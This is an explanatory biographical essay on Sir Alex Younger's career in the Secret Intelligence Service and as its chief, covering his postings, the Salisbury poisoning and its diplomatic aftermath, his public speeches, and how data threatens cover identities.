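# Sir Alex Younger: career in the Secret Intelligence Service and as its chief, 2014–2020

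## The Secret Intelligence Service and Younger's career before 2014

Sir Alex Younger (4 July 1963 – 2 June 2026) was a British intelligence officer who headed the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), the foreign intelligence agency commonly known as MI6, from November 2014 to September 2020. He was its longest-serving chief in fifty years, according to the University of St Andrews' *Remembering St Andrews alumnus and former MI6 Chief, Sir Alex Younger KCMG* (2026). His tenure coincided with the campaign against Islamic State, the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury and Britain's departure from the European Union.

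He had spent 23 years in the service by then, nearly all of them in secret, and the facts of those years are much harder to establish. *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*, the government's announcement of October 2014, has a few lines about them. The rest comes from his own recollections, from colleagues who wrote about him after he died, and from newspaper obituaries, at least one of which is badly wrong in places.

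### The service and its chief

Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, SIS obtains information about the "actions or intentions" of people outside the British Islands and performs "other tasks" relating to them. It may do this only for national security, for the country's economic well-being, or to prevent or detect serious crime. It specialises in human intelligence, or information from people. Its sister agency GCHQ handles intercepted communications, and MI5 handles security at home.

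Younger was an intelligence officer, a salaried member of the service. Officers recruit and run agents, who are outsiders that agree to help the service in secret. An agent is often somebody inside the organisation that Britain wants to understand. SIS's *About us* refers to "individuals who choose to help us collect intelligence".

The chief is known as C, after the first head, Sir Mansfield Cumming. C controls the service's operations and is responsible for its efficiency. The Foreign Secretary appoints C and holds C to account, and each year C reports on the service's work to the Foreign Secretary and the Prime Minister, as *Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS)* sets out. By law, C must make sure that the service collects no more information than it needs and does nothing to help a political party.

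SIS publicly names only one member of staff, its chief, known as C, according to its *Our Chief*. Secrecy about the other staff helps protect agents. Officers abroad often work under official cover, a diplomatic or other government post that conceals their real job, and a hostile state that identifies them can look at who has been meeting them. Younger told Time in 2020 that for many agents the "only protection is our ability to keep their identity secret". But somebody has to answer for the organisation, and the first chief whose name the public learned was Sir Colin McColl, who took over in 1989, according to City AM's *Our secret services need to learn how to come out*.

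### School, army and recruitment

Younger attended Marlborough College, an English boarding school, from 1976 to 1981. He told Spicer in *unemployedspy*, an interview for the school's magazine after he retired, that he had been "quite a languid character" with poor exam results, and that he liked mountaineering and computers. Teachers left him alone for days in the computer lab. He then went to the University of St Andrews on an army scholarship and read economics and computer science. The government's biographies, including *Alex Younger*, published while he was chief, mention only economics, but the university confirms both subjects. In a tribute for The Cipher Brief, his friend and successor Sir Richard Moore described the computer science graduate in him as "never far beneath the surface".

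His army service is the best-documented part of his early life, because the army publishes officers' appointments in the London Gazette. Younger's commission in the Royal Scots dates from 5 September 1986. He transferred to the Scots Guards that December, became a captain in April 1989 and moved to the reserve in April 1990, which ended his active service. *What spies can teach civil servants* (Dunton, 2019) reports a 2019 podcast in which he credited officer training at Sandhurst with teaching him self-discipline, which he did not think he had possessed "in abundance" before. He also commanded a platoon of 30, and valued the experience, but thought the "directive" leadership he learned there suited only situations in which the leader has control.

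How SIS found him is a bit less clear. In those days "you didn't apply, you got approached", he said in The Record's *Former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger on why "intelligence is fundamental"*, and he told the podcast that the approach had surprised him. The Herald's obituary, *The man known as C* (2026), places the first contact at St Andrews. If that is right, he did not take up the offer as a student, since he went into the army and joined SIS only in 1991. He told Time that he "prevaricated" because he understood some of the moral and personal responsibilities that the work would bring. That could mean he refused or just delayed for a long time.

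About a year between Younger's time in the army and his joining SIS is also unaccounted for. Richard Tomlinson, who joined the service at the same time as Younger and later broke with it, wrote a memoir called *The Big Breach*. Some readers have identified one of its characters, "Spencer", as Younger. Spencer is a St Andrews graduate and former Scots Guardsman whom SIS recruits while he is working in Afghanistan for the HALO Trust, a charity that clears landmines. The description fits, and Younger told CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal, in 2021 that he had been in Afghanistan "in the period after the Soviets left", which means after February 1989. But he did not say what he was doing there, and he might have gone for a charity or, a little later, for SIS. Tomlinson's use of a pseudonym leaves the identification unconfirmed.

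The service Younger joined had no formal existence in law until the 1994 Act. He told Spicer that each of the three agencies could "more or less" get what it wanted with its own resources, and that they worked in sealed compartments. He told The Record that in 1991 an officer could go anywhere and say anything, and nobody was in a position to check. He remembered with some fondness that his superiors trained him, gave him problems and largely left the method to him. By the time he retired, the agencies no longer worked in sealed compartments and officers no longer went unchecked.

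### The Balkans and Vienna

The government's 2014 note lists Younger's overseas postings as "Europe and the Middle East" and Afghanistan, without dates or cities. Any more precise details come from people's recollections.

The best-known episode of Younger's career before 2014 comes from his own 2018 speech at St Andrews, *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*. He recalled sitting at headquarters with a blank sheet of paper and the task of penetrating "an organisation intent on genocide in the Western Balkans". He did not name the organisation. He had to work out who belonged to it, who knew its plans and who might talk, and then go and meet them, often under a false identity and over a good deal of home-made alcohol. The aim was to form secret relationships with people who could explain what the parties to the war intended.

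The dates in this story are imprecise. Younger called it his first job and placed it in the mid-1990s, but he also said he was at headquarters within four years of joining a regiment, which points to about 1990. He joined SIS in 1991. Training and desk work may have filled his first few years, making this his first real operation, or he may have compressed the timeline for an audience of students. Nobody outside the service can verify the operation, and a serving chief who wants recruits has good reason to choose an appealing story. Still, he claimed only limited credit, saying that he and many others had "helped to pave the way" for later arrests and trials of war criminals.

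The Herald's obituary changed that sentence. It has Younger working "in disguise" and says without qualification that his action "led" to the arrests. In Younger's version, hundreds of thousands of victims had suffered "murder or displacement"; the obituary leaves out displacement, so it describes all of them as murdered. Standard estimates put the death toll of the Bosnian war at around 100,000.

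That obituary is also the main support for a posting in Vienna. The Herald lists the city alongside Bosnia and Afghanistan as a place where he worked as a case officer, handling agents directly. This is quite plausible, since Vienna has long been a favourite meeting place for spies and falls within the "Europe" of the official note. But the next sentence of the obituary describes Younger as "much involved" in getting Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, out of Moscow in 1985, when SIS smuggled him out through Finland. Younger turned 22 in July of that year, more than a year before his army commission and six years before he joined SIS. The claim cannot be right, and somebody probably confused him with an older officer. The Vienna posting is therefore only probable, with no usable date and nothing known about the work.

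### Dubai and the Khan network

The evidence for Younger's posting to Dubai is stronger because Moore had first-hand knowledge of it. Moore wrote that he and Younger got to know each other after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when each received his first appointment as head of station, the senior SIS officer in a foreign country. Both wanted Dubai, but Younger got it and Moore took Kuala Lumpur as a "consolation prize".

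Both of Moore's stations turned out to matter for the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had directed Pakistan's nuclear programme for 25 years and also ran a private business selling nuclear technology to other governments. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the official account from a British inquiry under Lord Butler, describes the case in extracts published by The Independent. Khan gave significant help to several countries' nuclear programmes, especially Libya's, and Britain acted with others to close his network down. The network sold equipment for enriching uranium, the step that turns natural uranium into fuel for a reactor or, if taken far enough, a bomb. Traders in Dubai handled much of the business, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya.

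Moore called this "one of the most important intelligence operations of that era" and wrote that he and Younger worked on it closely with the CIA. Other evidence supports the outline of his account. Moore's official biography lists a posting in Malaysia, Younger's mentions the "Middle East", which is consistent with Dubai, and the Butler committee praised the uncovering and dismantling of the network. Nobody has published which agents Younger ran, if any, what they reported, or how much this contributed compared with the work of the Americans and other SIS officers. Moore was writing about a dead friend and was mostly interested in describing him, as a man who was competitive towards the adversary and generous to colleagues. His account is therefore good evidence of Younger's character but weaker evidence of his part in the operation.

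### Kabul

The government said in 2014 that Younger had been "the senior SIS officer" in Afghanistan, and another tribute in The Cipher Brief describes him as head of station in Kabul, which is effectively the same job. Neither gives dates, but the posting must have come between Dubai and his return to London in 2009, a period when British troops were fighting the Taliban and Hamid Karzai was president.

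In the one story publicly known from his time in Kabul, Younger was competing with the CIA for time with Karzai and noticed that the president liked jam in his tea to keep off colds. He had blackberry jam sent from Britain, made by his mother-in-law, according to ThePrint's *Sir Alex Younger* (2026). Another obituary says his own mother made it, and such details often change as anecdotes are retold. If the story is broadly true, it illustrates one part of a head of station's job. Besides recruiting agents in secret, the officer deals openly with the host country's leaders, and access to a president with many visitors is worth some effort.

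### Counter-terrorism, 2009–2012

Younger came back to run the service's counter-terrorism work. According to CTC Sentinel and the university, he was appointed Director of Counter Terrorism in 2009. The government's note does not include the title, but its dates match, as he led this work "in the three years running up to the Olympic Games", held in London in summer 2012.

In counter-terrorism, MI5 and the police look for people in Britain who are planning attacks, while SIS tries to get inside the groups overseas that train or direct them. Younger told CTC Sentinel that SIS's job was to reveal what those groups were doing and to work with partners to stop it. He said Britain was a "medium-sized power" and would make a huge mistake by setting itself up as a global policeman, so the service had to concentrate on the people and places that directly threatened Britons and their allies. In practice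 this meant South Asia in particular, since extremists exploited the many family and social ties between Britain and that region. He thought intelligence work could not end terrorism, but gave others time to deal with its political and social causes.

This division of labour affects how much credit Younger can take for security at the 2012 Olympics. When the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, announced his promotion, he spoke of Younger "helping keep the country safe" during the Games. The Herald credits him with the "success" of a trouble-free Olympics, which leaves out MI5, the police and the armed forces. The Games did pass without a terrorist attack, but neither account names a plot that SIS helped to stop, so the size of his directorate's contribution is unknown.

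Counterterrorism had already changed by 2009, as Younger described in a 2021 interview with CTC Sentinel. Before 11 September 2001, he recalled, officials treated terrorism as a set of regional or national problems. Britain had decades of experience with the Irish Republican Army, so MI5 led the work and foreign partners mattered less. People knew in theory that a group in a failed state such as Afghanistan could attack their own cities, but they had not fully absorbed it, which he thought might have been a failure of imagination. The attacks made the connection immediately obvious and brought SIS fully into counterterrorism.

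It also upset one of the oldest rules in intelligence, "need to know", under which officers see only what their own task requires. The rule protects agents by limiting what a leak or a traitor can reveal, but it also keeps related information apart. One agency may hold a name and another a telephone number, and neither means anything until somebody puts them together. This separation is usually tolerable when a service is studying a foreign government's intentions, but often not when it is trying to find a bomber before he acts.

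Counter-terrorism therefore forced what Younger called a shift to "dare to share". He said the dangers of holding information back were frequently "far more forbidding than the risks of sharing", and called the change a "complete inversion" of normal practice. Data had to be shared too, because large collections of records rarely made sense until analysts compared them with others. Younger thought this use of data had changed the agencies' work far more than technology had changed the terrorists of the early 2000s.

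Younger acknowledged that sharing intelligence also carried risks. The most important partners were the countries where the threat originated, and few were liberal democracies. A British tip could lead to a suspect being detained by a force that mistreated prisoners, and intelligence received in return might have been obtained through that mistreatment. He said "really serious ethical and legal considerations" arose almost immediately, when officers felt a strong urge to act alongside the United States. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later examined how the service had coped. Younger's account is good evidence of how a senior officer understood the change twenty years later, but it gives no case in which sharing stopped an attack. Readers therefore have to take the benefits largely on trust, whereas there is a public record of the harms.

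### Running operations, 2012–2014

In 2012 Younger moved up again. The government's announcement of October 2014 describes him as "overseeing the Service's intelligence operations worldwide" for the previous two years. It gives no job title, and other sources differ. The second tribute in The Cipher Brief calls him "Director-General Operations". Markson (2026), in *Tributes paid to former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger*, calls him "head of operations", as do two speaker biographies, Concordia's *Sir Alex Younger* (2024) and Cliveden Literary Festival's *Alex Younger* (2023). The two biographies are nearly identical, so they probably come from one text, perhaps supplied by Younger's own office. Other accounts use "deputy director" or "director of operations and intelligence".

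"Deputy director" is the least likely to be right, or at least the most misleading, because in the British civil service it normally means a grade well below the top of an organisation. "Director-General Operations" is plausible, since Blaise Metreweli held a similar title, Director General Technology and Innovation, before she became chief of SIS in 2025. However, the service may have used other titles in 2012. "Head of operations" is the safest description, though the formal title remains unconfirmed. The sources agree that Younger was responsible for SIS officers' work worldwide and ranked one step below C.

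Sir John Sawers, the chief at the time, told Younger that he was among the possible successors. Younger later called this "an extraordinary moment", in remarks that ThePrint quoted, and said that he had never seen himself as a senior leader. Hammond announced his appointment on 3 October 2014, which ended what remained of his cover. Five years later, Younger told the podcast that some acquaintances had "never found it very plausible that I was a diplomat", which he said was a bit hurtful.

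## Six years as chief, 2014–2020

### The appointment

Hammond chose Younger with the agreement of the Prime Minister, David Cameron, according to *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*. Hammond cited Younger's "wealth of relevant experience", mentioning Afghanistan and the Olympics. Sawers said that Younger had played "a vital part" in modernising the service. Frank Gardner reported in BBC News' *MI6* that at least two other people in Whitehall had come close to being appointed.

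Gardner expected insiders to see Younger as a safe choice. Sawers had spent most of his career as a diplomat and was ambassador to the United Nations when he was named chief in 2009. Younger's appointment returned the job to somebody who had risen through SIS.

Most of what is publicly known about the service's work over the next six years comes from Younger himself or from Moore's tribute in The Cipher Brief. Moore worked outside SIS for most of that period, as ambassador to Turkey until the end of 2017 and then in the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office, before succeeding Younger. He would have learned a lot in these jobs, and as chief he could read the files. But he was writing in memory of a friend and included very little that readers could check. His one rough figure, for Russian officers expelled after the Salisbury attack, is too high.

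### Islamic State

When Younger took over in November 2014, Islamic State had already seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. He told CTC Sentinel that the group's speed had surprised him, though its appearance had not. He had worried about President Bashar al-Assad's brutality towards Syrians, which he thought fed the group, and he saw Iraq as a "textbook environment" for radicalisation. Former members of Saddam Hussein's intelligence apparatus then joined the group and brought professional security skills to what might otherwise have been a scattered insurgency. The group was also much better at online propaganda than earlier jihadists. Younger thought that nobody could have foreseen how these unrelated factors would combine, and that officials "can't beat ourselves up" for missing the scale of it. He had been running SIS's operations worldwide while the group grew, so he was not a neutral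 judge.

The territory made Islamic State more dangerous to Britain. It drew in recruits from Britain and other countries, who kept their links with people at home and could use them to organise attacks. British members were prominent in the group's campaign, and Younger called this a source of "extreme national shame". Moore wrote of a "significant reorientation" of SIS's counter-terrorism effort in response, but did not say how many officers moved or what they stopped doing.

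In December 2018, Younger said at St Andrews that SIS and its sister agencies had disrupted "multiple serious Daesh attack plans" from overseas since his previous speech two years earlier. These attacks would have caused significant loss of life, he said, and some of the work had helped France and Germany to prevent attacks. He also said that some of SIS's agents had "paid the ultimate price".

He is unlikely to have invented these claims, because he made them on the record and ministers and parliamentary overseers could have contradicted him. But he did not say how many plots "multiple" meant, how far any of them had got, which agency had found them, or how many agents had died.

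Those two years also included Britain's worst run of terrorist attacks since 2005. On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi murdered 22 people by detonating a bomb in a crowd leaving a concert at Manchester Arena. Other attackers struck at Westminster, London Bridge and Finsbury Park that year. Younger later used Manchester as an example of a "spontaneous, non-directed attack", which he thought could be as devastating as a plot run by a network. A foreign intelligence service has less to find before such an attack, because there may be no organiser overseas for an agent to report on.

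CTC Sentinel asked Younger why Britain had escaped anything on the scale of the Paris attacks of November 2015. He partly credited decades of experience and close cooperation between agencies, but also luck. French and Belgian nationals happened to hold influential positions in Islamic State, and guns are easier to get on the continent. He did not think anyone would ever know the reason for certain.

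An international coalition and local forces drove Islamic State from its last territory in Syria in March 2019. Younger counted SIS's part in this among the things he was most proud of, but he did not say what that part was.

### The Salisbury poisoning

Sergei Skripal was an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, when SIS recruited him as an agent in the 1990s, according to BBC News' *The Skripal poisonings*. A Russian court convicted him of treason in 2006. Four years later Russia pardoned him and released him in a prisoner exchange with the United States and Britain, and he settled in Salisbury, in south-west England.

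The fullest account of the attempt to kill Sergei Skripal is *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), by Lord Hughes, the former Supreme Court judge who chaired the public inquiry. Hughes wrote that he was "sure" of a fact only when the evidence proved it beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. Much of the account below meets that standard.

Three members of a GRU unit flew from Moscow to London on Friday 2 March 2018 under the aliases Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. Petrov and Boshirov scouted Skripal's house on Saturday. They returned on Sunday 4 March, most likely around midday, and put a Novichok on his front door handle.

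Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union or Russia developed. They block the enzymes that regulate one of the body's chemical messengers, so the nerves become overstimulated, the heart slows and breathing can stop. A tiny amount on the skin can kill. Skripal and his daughter Yulia, who was visiting him, collapsed in the city centre that afternoon. Both survived after long periods of unconsciousness. The poison also injured a police officer, Nick Bailey, who survived. Petrov and Boshirov were already on a flight home that evening when it became clear that this might be a deliberate attack.

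They had left behind a bottle of the poison, disguised as Nina Ricci perfume. Charlie Rowley, a local man, probably found it within a few days, though Hughes could not establish where. On 30 June, at his flat in Amesbury, seven miles from Salisbury, he gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who put some on her wrists. Her heart had stopped before the ambulance arrived. She died on 8 July, aged 44, and Hughes was sure that no treatment could have saved her.

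Hughes was also sure that the order came from a very high level in Russia, and he concluded that President Putin must have authorised it. This was a strong inference, because access to Novichok was probably very restricted. Russia had also released Skripal under a presidential pardon, and an official who reversed that decision on his own initiative would have been taking an enormous risk. Hughes heard secret evidence on the question too. He thought Russia wanted a public show of power more than revenge, since professional officers could probably have staged an accident. Russia denied responsibility and took no part in the inquiry.

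### Winning over the allies

The Prime Minister, Theresa May, told Parliament on 14 March that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats. Officials had identified them as undeclared intelligence officers, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron* (2018). Chatham House noted that Britain's reprisals went "appreciably further" than its response to the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector poisoned in London in 2006. Britain had expelled four diplomats in that case. Russia replied by expelling 23 British diplomats and closing the British consulate in St Petersburg and the British Council in Moscow, according to the UK government's *Salisbury attack*. Some of the expelled British diplomats may have been SIS officers, since SIS also uses official cover, but nobody has confirmed this.

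Expelling equal numbers of each other's diplomats would have harmed Britain about as much as Russia. To do Russia more damage, Britain needed other governments to expel Russians too. Most of those governments had not been attacked themselves, so they had to believe the British account of who was responsible before they would act.

Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory identified the poison, and laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the international ban on such weapons, later confirmed this. Britain relied partly on intelligence to judge who had used it, since chemical analysis could not show that. President Macron told May on 15 March that France agreed that Russia was the only plausible culprit, and NATO described "intensive consultations" among its members over the following two weeks.

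Nobody has published what British officials told their allies in those meetings. Hughes examined the best clue, a letter that Sir Mark Sedwill, the national security adviser, sent to NATO's Secretary General on 13 April. Sedwill disclosed that Russia had studied ways of delivering nerve agents, including by door handle, and that the GRU had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts from about 2013. The letter came more than two weeks after the main expulsions, so it cannot have caused them, but officials had probably already shared similar material in private. Revealing it carried some risk, because Russia could see what Britain knew and might work out how Britain had learned it.

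Younger said in 2018 that the allies' trust in British intelligence "meant a huge amount to us". He also said Britain had argued to them that the expulsions served their own interests as much as they showed solidarity, because Russia could do the same to them. Moore wrote that Younger "led the intelligence response". That is probably true, given his job, but May, the Foreign Office and British diplomats also had to persuade governments to act, and no public evidence shows how much of the result was due to Younger.

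### How many Russians left

Moore credited this response with helping to drive out "hundreds" of Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, but the official figure is lower. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) reported in 2020 that 29 countries and NATO had expelled 153 intelligence officers and diplomats (Wikisource, *ISC Russia Report*).

Other counts broadly agree. Chatham House counts 23 expulsions from Britain, more than 120 from 26 other countries and seven from NATO, just over 150 in total. 5 Essex's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025), by barristers who worked on the inquiry, also gives 153, but from 28 countries. The early totals were lower, probably because governments were still joining. The numbers varied widely by country. According to CTV News, the United States expelled 60 people and Ukraine 13, while Germany, France and Poland expelled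 four each. Britain and the United States together account for more than half of the total.

The ISC's figure of 153 includes diplomats, so the number of intelligence officers expelled could be lower, and it was certainly not hundreds. Moore may have been thinking of the larger expulsions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when he was chief. Younger's description, the "largest ever collective expulsion of Russian intelligence officers", is easier to defend.

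It is harder to say what the expulsions achieved. Younger said they had significantly degraded Russian intelligence, and Moore called the setback "lasting". Neither gave evidence, and both had helped run British policy towards Russia. Still, losing so many officers at once must have disrupted Russian operations for a while.

Younger's larger aim was to convince Russia that such attacks were not worth the risk. In August 2020, a few weeks before Younger retired, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The German government said tests had found a Novichok. Hughes made no finding on the case. If the Germans were right and Russia was responsible, the expulsions had not deterred it from using this kind of poison, at least at home.

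### The protection of Skripal

The Sturgess inquiry also examined whether the British state should have protected Skripal better. Hughes found failings in how it had managed him as an exchanged prisoner, in particular that officials had not carried out enough regular written assessments of the risk to him. He thought such assessments mattered even when officials reasonably believed the danger was small, because writing down the reasons makes people think more clearly and lets others revisit the judgement later.

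But Hughes did not think better paperwork would have prevented the attack. He considered it reasonable at the time to judge an assassination unlikely, though that judgement proved wrong. Litvinenko had been a noisy campaigner whom Russia had never punished, whereas Skripal had served time in prison and received a pardon. Skripal said he had decided against a new name because he wanted "as normal a life as possible", and that he had refused security cameras. Hughes concluded that only hiding him completely would have worked, and that the known risk did not justify a measure that would have cut him off from his family.

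The Sturgess family's solicitors, Birnberg Peirce, were harsher, saying that the lack of regular assessments had put the British public at risk. This criticism has some merit. Relations with Russia worsened sharply in 2014, and the GRU had by then taken an interest in Yulia's emails, which Hughes agreed made it necessary to keep her father's safety under review. According to BBC News, Skripal was also talking to European intelligence services, and "top spies" later admitted that they had been wrong to assume his pardon would protect him. A proper review in 2015 or 2016 would have had to consider all of this and might have raised the estimate of the danger, although Skripal could still have refused to move.

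How far this reflects on Younger is unclear. Hughes's published conclusions do not say which agency was at fault, and his section on the details of Skripal's security remains secret. The period he examined began in 2010, under Sawers, but Younger was chief for the last three years and four months of it. In his 2018 speech, Younger talked about the response to the attack but did not mention Skripal's protection.

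### Ukraine, the CIA and Europe

Moore wrote that Younger, alongside the CIA, "invested heavily" in Ukraine's intelligence and security services years before the 2022 invasion. This may prove to be one of the more important things SIS did under Younger, since Ukraine's services were soon fighting a full-scale war. But Moore's tribute is the only source for it here, and he did not say when the help began, what it cost or what it consisted of. He also said that Younger saw the threat from hostile states returning "earlier than many", but Russia had annexed Crimea eight months before Younger took over, and Gardner had listed Russia's next moves in Ukraine among the new chief's main problems. If Younger was early, it was probably in putting resources into the problem while Islamic State was taking up so much attention.

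Moore is also the main source on relations with Washington. Younger worked with the CIA directors John Brennan, Mike Pompeo and Gina Haspel. He and Brennan started annual meetings between the senior leaders of the two services, which must have begun before Brennan left office in January 2017. The idea was that institutions trust each other more when their leaders know each other.

According to Moore, some people at the CIA occasionally treated SIS as "a particularly capable vetted unit". A vetted unit is a foreign team that an American agency screens and supports to work on American priorities. Younger would "gently but unmistakably" correct them. Because the CIA is far larger than SIS, a chief who wanted to remain a partner had to keep SIS from becoming a subordinate. Moore gave no example of a disagreement in which Younger got his way.

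Moore wrote that SIS's relationships with European services came through Brexit "intact", and there is some evidence for this beyond his word. In March 2018, during the exit negotiations, many EU governments accepted Britain's assessment of the Salisbury attack and expelled Russians because of it. Younger's statement about helping France and Germany against terrorist plots covers the same period. Intelligence services also deal with each other largely outside EU institutions, so Brexit did not automatically end their arrangements. But Younger retired three months before the post-Brexit transition period ended, so his record cannot show how well these relationships held up after that.

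Covid was his last big problem as chief. Intelligence officers cannot do much of their work from home, because secret material must stay in secure buildings and agents often need to meet someone in person. Travel restrictions and empty streets would have made meetings harder to arrange and easier to notice. Moore wrote that SIS needed a "wholesale re-engineering" to keep running operations and protecting agents, and that Younger led it with "clarity and compassion". Moore was still at the Foreign Office during those months, so he saw only the results at first hand, and did not describe what had changed.

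### A longer term and the handover

Recent chiefs had served about five years, which would have taken Younger to late 2019. The government asked him to stay longer to provide stability during the Brexit negotiations. Accounts differ on whether it asked him in 2018 or 2019. Newspapers reported in February 2019 that he was likely to stay and in April that he had agreed, so the decision was more likely made in 2019, though discussions may have started earlier. His son Sam died in an accident at the end of March 2019, and Younger remained chief for another 18 months.

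Younger was knighted in the Queen's Birthday Honours in June 2019, as a Knight Commander of the Order of St Michael and St George, an order mainly for diplomats and others who serve Britain abroad. His successor, Moore, received the same honour while he was chief, so it probably reflects the post more than any particular success. The government named Moore as the next chief in July 2020. Younger left on 30 September, and Moore took over the following day.

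Younger served as chief for five years and eleven months, which the service's notice of his death gives as six years (MI6, 2026). This supports the claim that he was the longest-serving chief in fifty years. Sir Dick White, who retired in 1968, served for about twelve years. Among the chiefs between them whose exact dates are published, Sir John Scarlett served longest, at five and a half years from 2004 to 2009. Only the years are available for several of the others, but none appears to have served much more than five. Without the extension, Younger would have served as long as Sawers but not as long as Scarlett.

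## His speeches in office and the scrutiny of the service

Younger rarely spoke in public as chief. His St Andrews speech in December 2018 was only his second in four years, and he told the audience why: "I am a spy. And less is more." He also gave a handful of interviews and appeared on the occasional panel. Over the same years the ISC published findings on the service, and those on the treatment of prisoners and the attention given to Russia were much less favourable to it than his speeches.

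### The "fundamental threat"

Younger gave his first speech on 8 December 2016, to about 30 journalists at Vauxhall Cross, the SIS headquarters in London. No chief had made a public speech there before. According to Forces News' *MI6 Head Slams Russia In First Speech*, the guests saw a garage, a hallway with a Christmas tree and a small lecture theatre, and some found the occasion less open than earlier chiefs' speeches elsewhere.

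The most immediate danger he described was terrorism. He called its scale "unprecedented" and said the British agencies had disrupted 12 plots since June 2013. Reuters' *British spy chief says Islamic State plotting attacks* (2016) quoted him as saying that Islamic State's planners were looking for ways to attack Britain "without ever having to leave Syria". He thought Russia and Assad were making the threat worse because, by treating everyone who opposed Assad as a terrorist, they alienated the Syrians whose help any campaign against the extremists would need. In Aleppo, he said, they sought to "make a desert and call it peace", a line from the Roman historian Tacitus.

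Forces News thought his real worry was that such Syrians would drift into groups like Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, formerly al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. That fear was about half right. The group became the core of the force that overthrew Assad in December 2024, but Britain then had dealings with its leaders and in 2025 removed it from the list of banned terrorist organisations.

The passage that people remember was about hybrid threats, meaning the cyber attacks, propaganda and subversion that states use below the level of war. He called the risks "profound" and said they "represent a fundamental threat to our sovereignty", according to BBC News' *Terrorism most immediate threat to UK, says MI6*. International Business Times UK's *MI6 chief warns Russian-style 'hybrid warfare' poses threat to democracies* reports his argument that the connections that make globalisation work also let a hostile state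 pursue its aims "deniably". A government can reach another country's voters or companies through the internet without sending anybody across a border, and then deny having done so. He did not name Russia at this point, but most listeners assumed that he meant it.

Reports differed on what Younger had called a "fundamental threat". Business Standard's *James Bond would not get job as real spy* (2016) applied the phrase to terrorism, whereas the BBC and STV News' *IS 'plotting violent terror attacks on UK from Syria'* both applied it to hybrid warfare. The second reading is almost certainly right, because he went on to say that the risks should concern everybody who shared "democratic values". By the end of 2016 Younger was describing hostile states in the gravest terms, while still treating terrorism as more urgent.

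### Fourth generation espionage

In his more ambitious 2018 speech, Younger argued that SIS had adapted to the world wars, the Cold War and international terrorism, and now needed a "fourth generation" of espionage for hybrid threats.

He began by saying that countries had relied for their security on the boundaries between virtual and real, domestic and international, states and other groups, and war and peace. Britain's institutions follow those boundaries, with one agency for threats at home and another for intelligence abroad, and different laws for war and peacetime. An opponent who operates on a boundary can do damage while people are still deciding who should deal with it. Younger's example was Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. It presupposes that people can tell war from peace, and he said opponents were trying to obscure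 that distinction. He added that they were exploiting this ambiguity and the divisions in Western societies, but had created neither.

Younger's first answer was partnership, because when an opponent probes a country in several places at once, each department may see one small incident and miss the campaign. The government's Fusion Doctrine, adopted earlier in 2018, was meant to bring all of the state's capabilities together against such threats. Within SIS, this meant agent-runners working in teams with analysts, linguists, data scientists and engineers, which Younger contrasted with the blank sheet of paper from his Balkans story. He also wanted SIS to work more closely with MI5, GCHQ, the police, the armed forces and foreign services. This is sensible, though he gave no case in which joint work had revealed a campaign that one agency would have missed.

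The second answer was covert action, which means influencing events abroad while hiding the government's role. Younger said that when he joined, the main job was finding out secrets. He said it was now "not enough to know what your adversary is doing", and the service also had to be able to change an opponent's behaviour. The 1994 Act already allowed this, since it lets SIS perform "other tasks" as well as collect information.

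He said terrorism was the main reason for the change, and described SIS going to the source of a plot overseas and disrupting it through partners. His two examples of penalising states, by contrast, were not covert. One was the expulsion of Russian officers after Salisbury. The other was Britain's public accusation, in February 2018, that Russia was behind NotPetya, a destructive computer attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. Between them he said "We can do this to any opponent at any time", which sounds menacing but is hard to interpret, because "this" had so far meant exposing the Salisbury attackers and expelling Russian officers. Perhaps he wanted Russia to wonder what else Britain could do.

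There is also a tension between Britain's complaints about deniable action by others and its promise to "master" such action itself. Younger replied that Britain acted under its own laws, with ministers' authority and independent oversight, and did not seek to destabilise Russia. That is a real difference, but the public cannot see most covert action, so how convincing his reply is depends on how well the overseers do their job.

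The third answer was technology. Cyber was the service's fastest-growing directorate, and a new National Security Strategic Investment Fund let it work with private technology companies and academics. Younger wanted to give authority to those closest to a problem, because newcomers would often understand it better than people "like me, steeped in experience". That month he also raised concerns about the Chinese company Huawei's role in Britain's 5G network. The government allowed Huawei a limited role, then decided in July 2020 to remove it altogether, after American sanctions made its equipment harder to rely on.

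### How data exposes a false identity

Younger said in the speech that the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to "the traditional operating methods of a secret intelligence agency". C4ISRNET's *In rare speech, MI6 chief says cyber brings potentially existential challenge* (2018) reported this as a challenge to liberal democracies instead. He thought democracies should approach the technology with confidence because they had invented it. His worry about its effect on spying was not new. Two years earlier, Intel Today's *Who Is Who in World Intelligence and Security Agencies* (2016) reported that he had called the information revolution an "existential threat and a golden opportunity".

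Early in Younger's career, in the 1990s, an officer travelling under a false name needed a good passport, a few supporting documents and a story that would hold up under some questioning. Border guards had little to check these against. Three kinds of data have since made such travel much harder.

Biometrics can expose an officer who travels under a new name. If the officer once entered a country as a student and gave fingerprints, the prints will match the old name on the next visit, even if the passport is new. Face recognition can make the same match from a photograph.

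A single airline booking means little, but a security service that keeps years of travel records can search them for two strangers who always arrive within a day of each other, or for a businessman whose trips coincide with those of a known spy.

Having no online traces can be as revealing as having the wrong ones. A man of 40 with no old photographs, former colleagues or credit history looks odd. Inventing a past for him takes years, and his real one may still be visible on a school friend's page.

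Because the data lasts, an identity that worked at the time can also fail ten years later and endanger agents the officer met long before.

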